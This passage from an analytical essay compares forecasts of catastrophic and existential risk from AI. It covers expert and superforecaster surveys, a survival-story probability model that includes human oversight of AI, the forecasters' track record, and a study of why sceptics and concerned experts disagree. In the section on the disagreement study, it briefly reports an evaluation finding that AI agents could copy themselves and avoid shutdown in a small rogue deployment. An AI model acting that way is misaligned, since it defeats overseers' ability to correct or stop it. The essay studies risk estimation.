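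This refers to a much smaller event than the Institute's forecasts do, although it sounds far more alarming. According to the team's summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, "catastrophic" meant any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm. A badly designed trading program could meet this definition through financial losses alone, without hurting anybody.

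Even so, the two panels are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The Institute's experts gave at most a 25% chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some of the difference may come from overlap, since one huge cyberattack could count under several of the 24 headings, and some may come from intangible harm, such as damage to democracy or privacy.

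A reader of the team's summary asks whether the experts would have given similar answers about harm from any cause. If so, they may be associating AI with every risk only because it is now used almost everywhere. The Institute's 2026 survey has the same problem. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some experts who gave higher shares argued that AI will be involved in nearly every path to catastrophe, but it could be involved in a catastrophe that would have happened anyway.

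### Forecasts of losing control

Surveys that count deaths miss the gradual loss of control described earlier. The closest question in the Institute's 2026 survey is about democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more backsliding argued that AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression easier.

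A 25% chance of this is very worrying, but it isn't a 25% chance of permanent disempowerment. An authoritarian country is still under human control, and six of the eight democracies could remain democratic. The forecast is more useful as a warning that governments may become less accountable during the years when they would need to keep AI under control.

### Building an estimate from survival stories

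A different approach is to break the question into parts. Dung multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways in which humanity could survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
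- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying us.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

Humanity needs only one of these to work, so it is destroyed only if all four fail. The philosophers estimate the chance that each fails, assuming that those before it have failed, and multiply. If each has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. They work through several other combinations:

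| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's result is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each survival story differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the total risk below 5%.

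That is a fair challenge to people who dismiss the risk without saying why we would survive. But the philosophers are considering a period of a few thousand years, and a technical plateau is much less plausible over that period than over the next thirteen years. The 2026 panel's forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. If the first survival story has an 80% chance of lasting until then and the others stay at 50%, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to 2.5%. "Destroyed" here also includes people losing so much autonomy that they can no longer make meaningful choices, but it excludes a world in which AI holds political power and people run their own private lives. That world would be an existential catastrophe if the loss of political control were permanent.

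Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look too low or too high. Each extra way to survive lowers the result, so a fifth survival story with a 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3.1%. If humanity must instead escape five separate dangers, with a 90% chance of escaping each, it escapes them all only 59% of the time, and the risk is 41%. People who break disaster into many necessary steps will tend to get a low number, while those who do the same for survival will tend to get a high one, even if every probability sounds moderate.

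The largest error may come from treating the steps as independent. Cappelen and colleagues recognise that conflict between AI and people would make both alignment and oversight harder. In the extreme case, all four survival stories would succeed or fail together, and if each had a 50% chance on its own, the risk would be 50% instead of 6.25%. Their method allows for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier failures, but it is easy to enter 50% four times without considering how those failures change the odds.

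### How well have these forecasters done?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The clearest finding about AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that it advanced faster than either group expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

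The newer panel has made similar mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though it solved five of 15 problems, so chance may have helped. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before that survey had closed.

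In 2025 the panel also gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November 2026. The low forecasts may still be correct on a technicality, because the question depends on recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require a wait of at least two years. But many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities had doubted that current AI could produce such a proof.

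These errors are a good reason to expect faster progress than the panel does, but a weaker reason to raise its catastrophe forecasts, because each forecast already assumes either slow or rapid progress. Someone who thinks the panel underestimates AI's abilities should mainly give more weight to the forecasts that assume rapid progress.

Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100, so the errors don't show that worried people are better forecasters either. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual. The rules benefited from the many unlikely events that didn't happen, so their success gives little reassurance about existential risk.

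Forecasts for dates after 2030 couldn't be checked against outcomes in time, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. They may have had better judgement in general, or they may just have known the other superforecasters well, since superforecasters are a fairly small community.

Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on the format of the answer. In a 2023 survey by the Institute, people who gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When people had to express it as one in some number, and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. This is an extreme case, and the tournament's participants spent months on their forecasts. Still, a figure such as 0.0001% may reflect how somebody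 chose to write "almost impossible" more than the size of the risk.

### Does discussion bring people together?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, investigated why forecasters disagree so much. In spring 2023, the project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

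The sceptics' median probability for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the increased attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

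The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants drew a comparison with the large animals that died out after humans arrived. The groups' estimates were much closer for a wider set of severely bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group's median date by which AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. So they disagree largely about timing, which is what matters for a forecast to 2040.

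The definition of existential catastrophe was also very narrow. Either everyone had to die, or the world economy or population had to stay below a very low level for at least a million years, so an AI dictatorship over eight billion well-fed people would not have counted.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory. One of the most informative tests was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment partly meets this test. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

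### Did anyone ask about a breakthrough outside LLMs?

None of these surveys reports a probability of catastrophe from a breakthrough outside LLMs. The closest is a question the Institute asked in spring 2026 about what would enable or block AGI by 2040. When forecasters mention such a breakthrough in their written reasons, they mostly treat the need for it as grounds for expecting slower progress. Several who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium Problem told Murphy and colleagues that it would need "entirely new architectures". Some of the tournament's teams likewise thought that advanced AI might not arrive in time because it would require new breakthroughs. Byrnes also thinks a breakthrough is needed, but sees it as the source of the danger.

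The slow-progress forecast roughly limits how much risk the panel could have assigned to an obscure breakthrough. The scenario assumes that AI is still only a capable assistant at the end of 2030, so the forecast includes the risk from a new paradigm that arrives later in the 2030s. The total risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe in that scenario is about 0.5% by the end of 2039, and an obscure breakthrough can account for only part of it. That total is close to the sceptic's 0.6% in the four-step estimate, though the sceptic's figure also includes disempowerment.

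This should not be read as a considered rejection of Byrnes's argument. In the panel's first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, or about eight minutes on each. That may be enough time to extend a trend, but it is hardly enough to judge whether a simple learning algorithm remains to be discovered. Nothing in the question would have prompted an expert to try.
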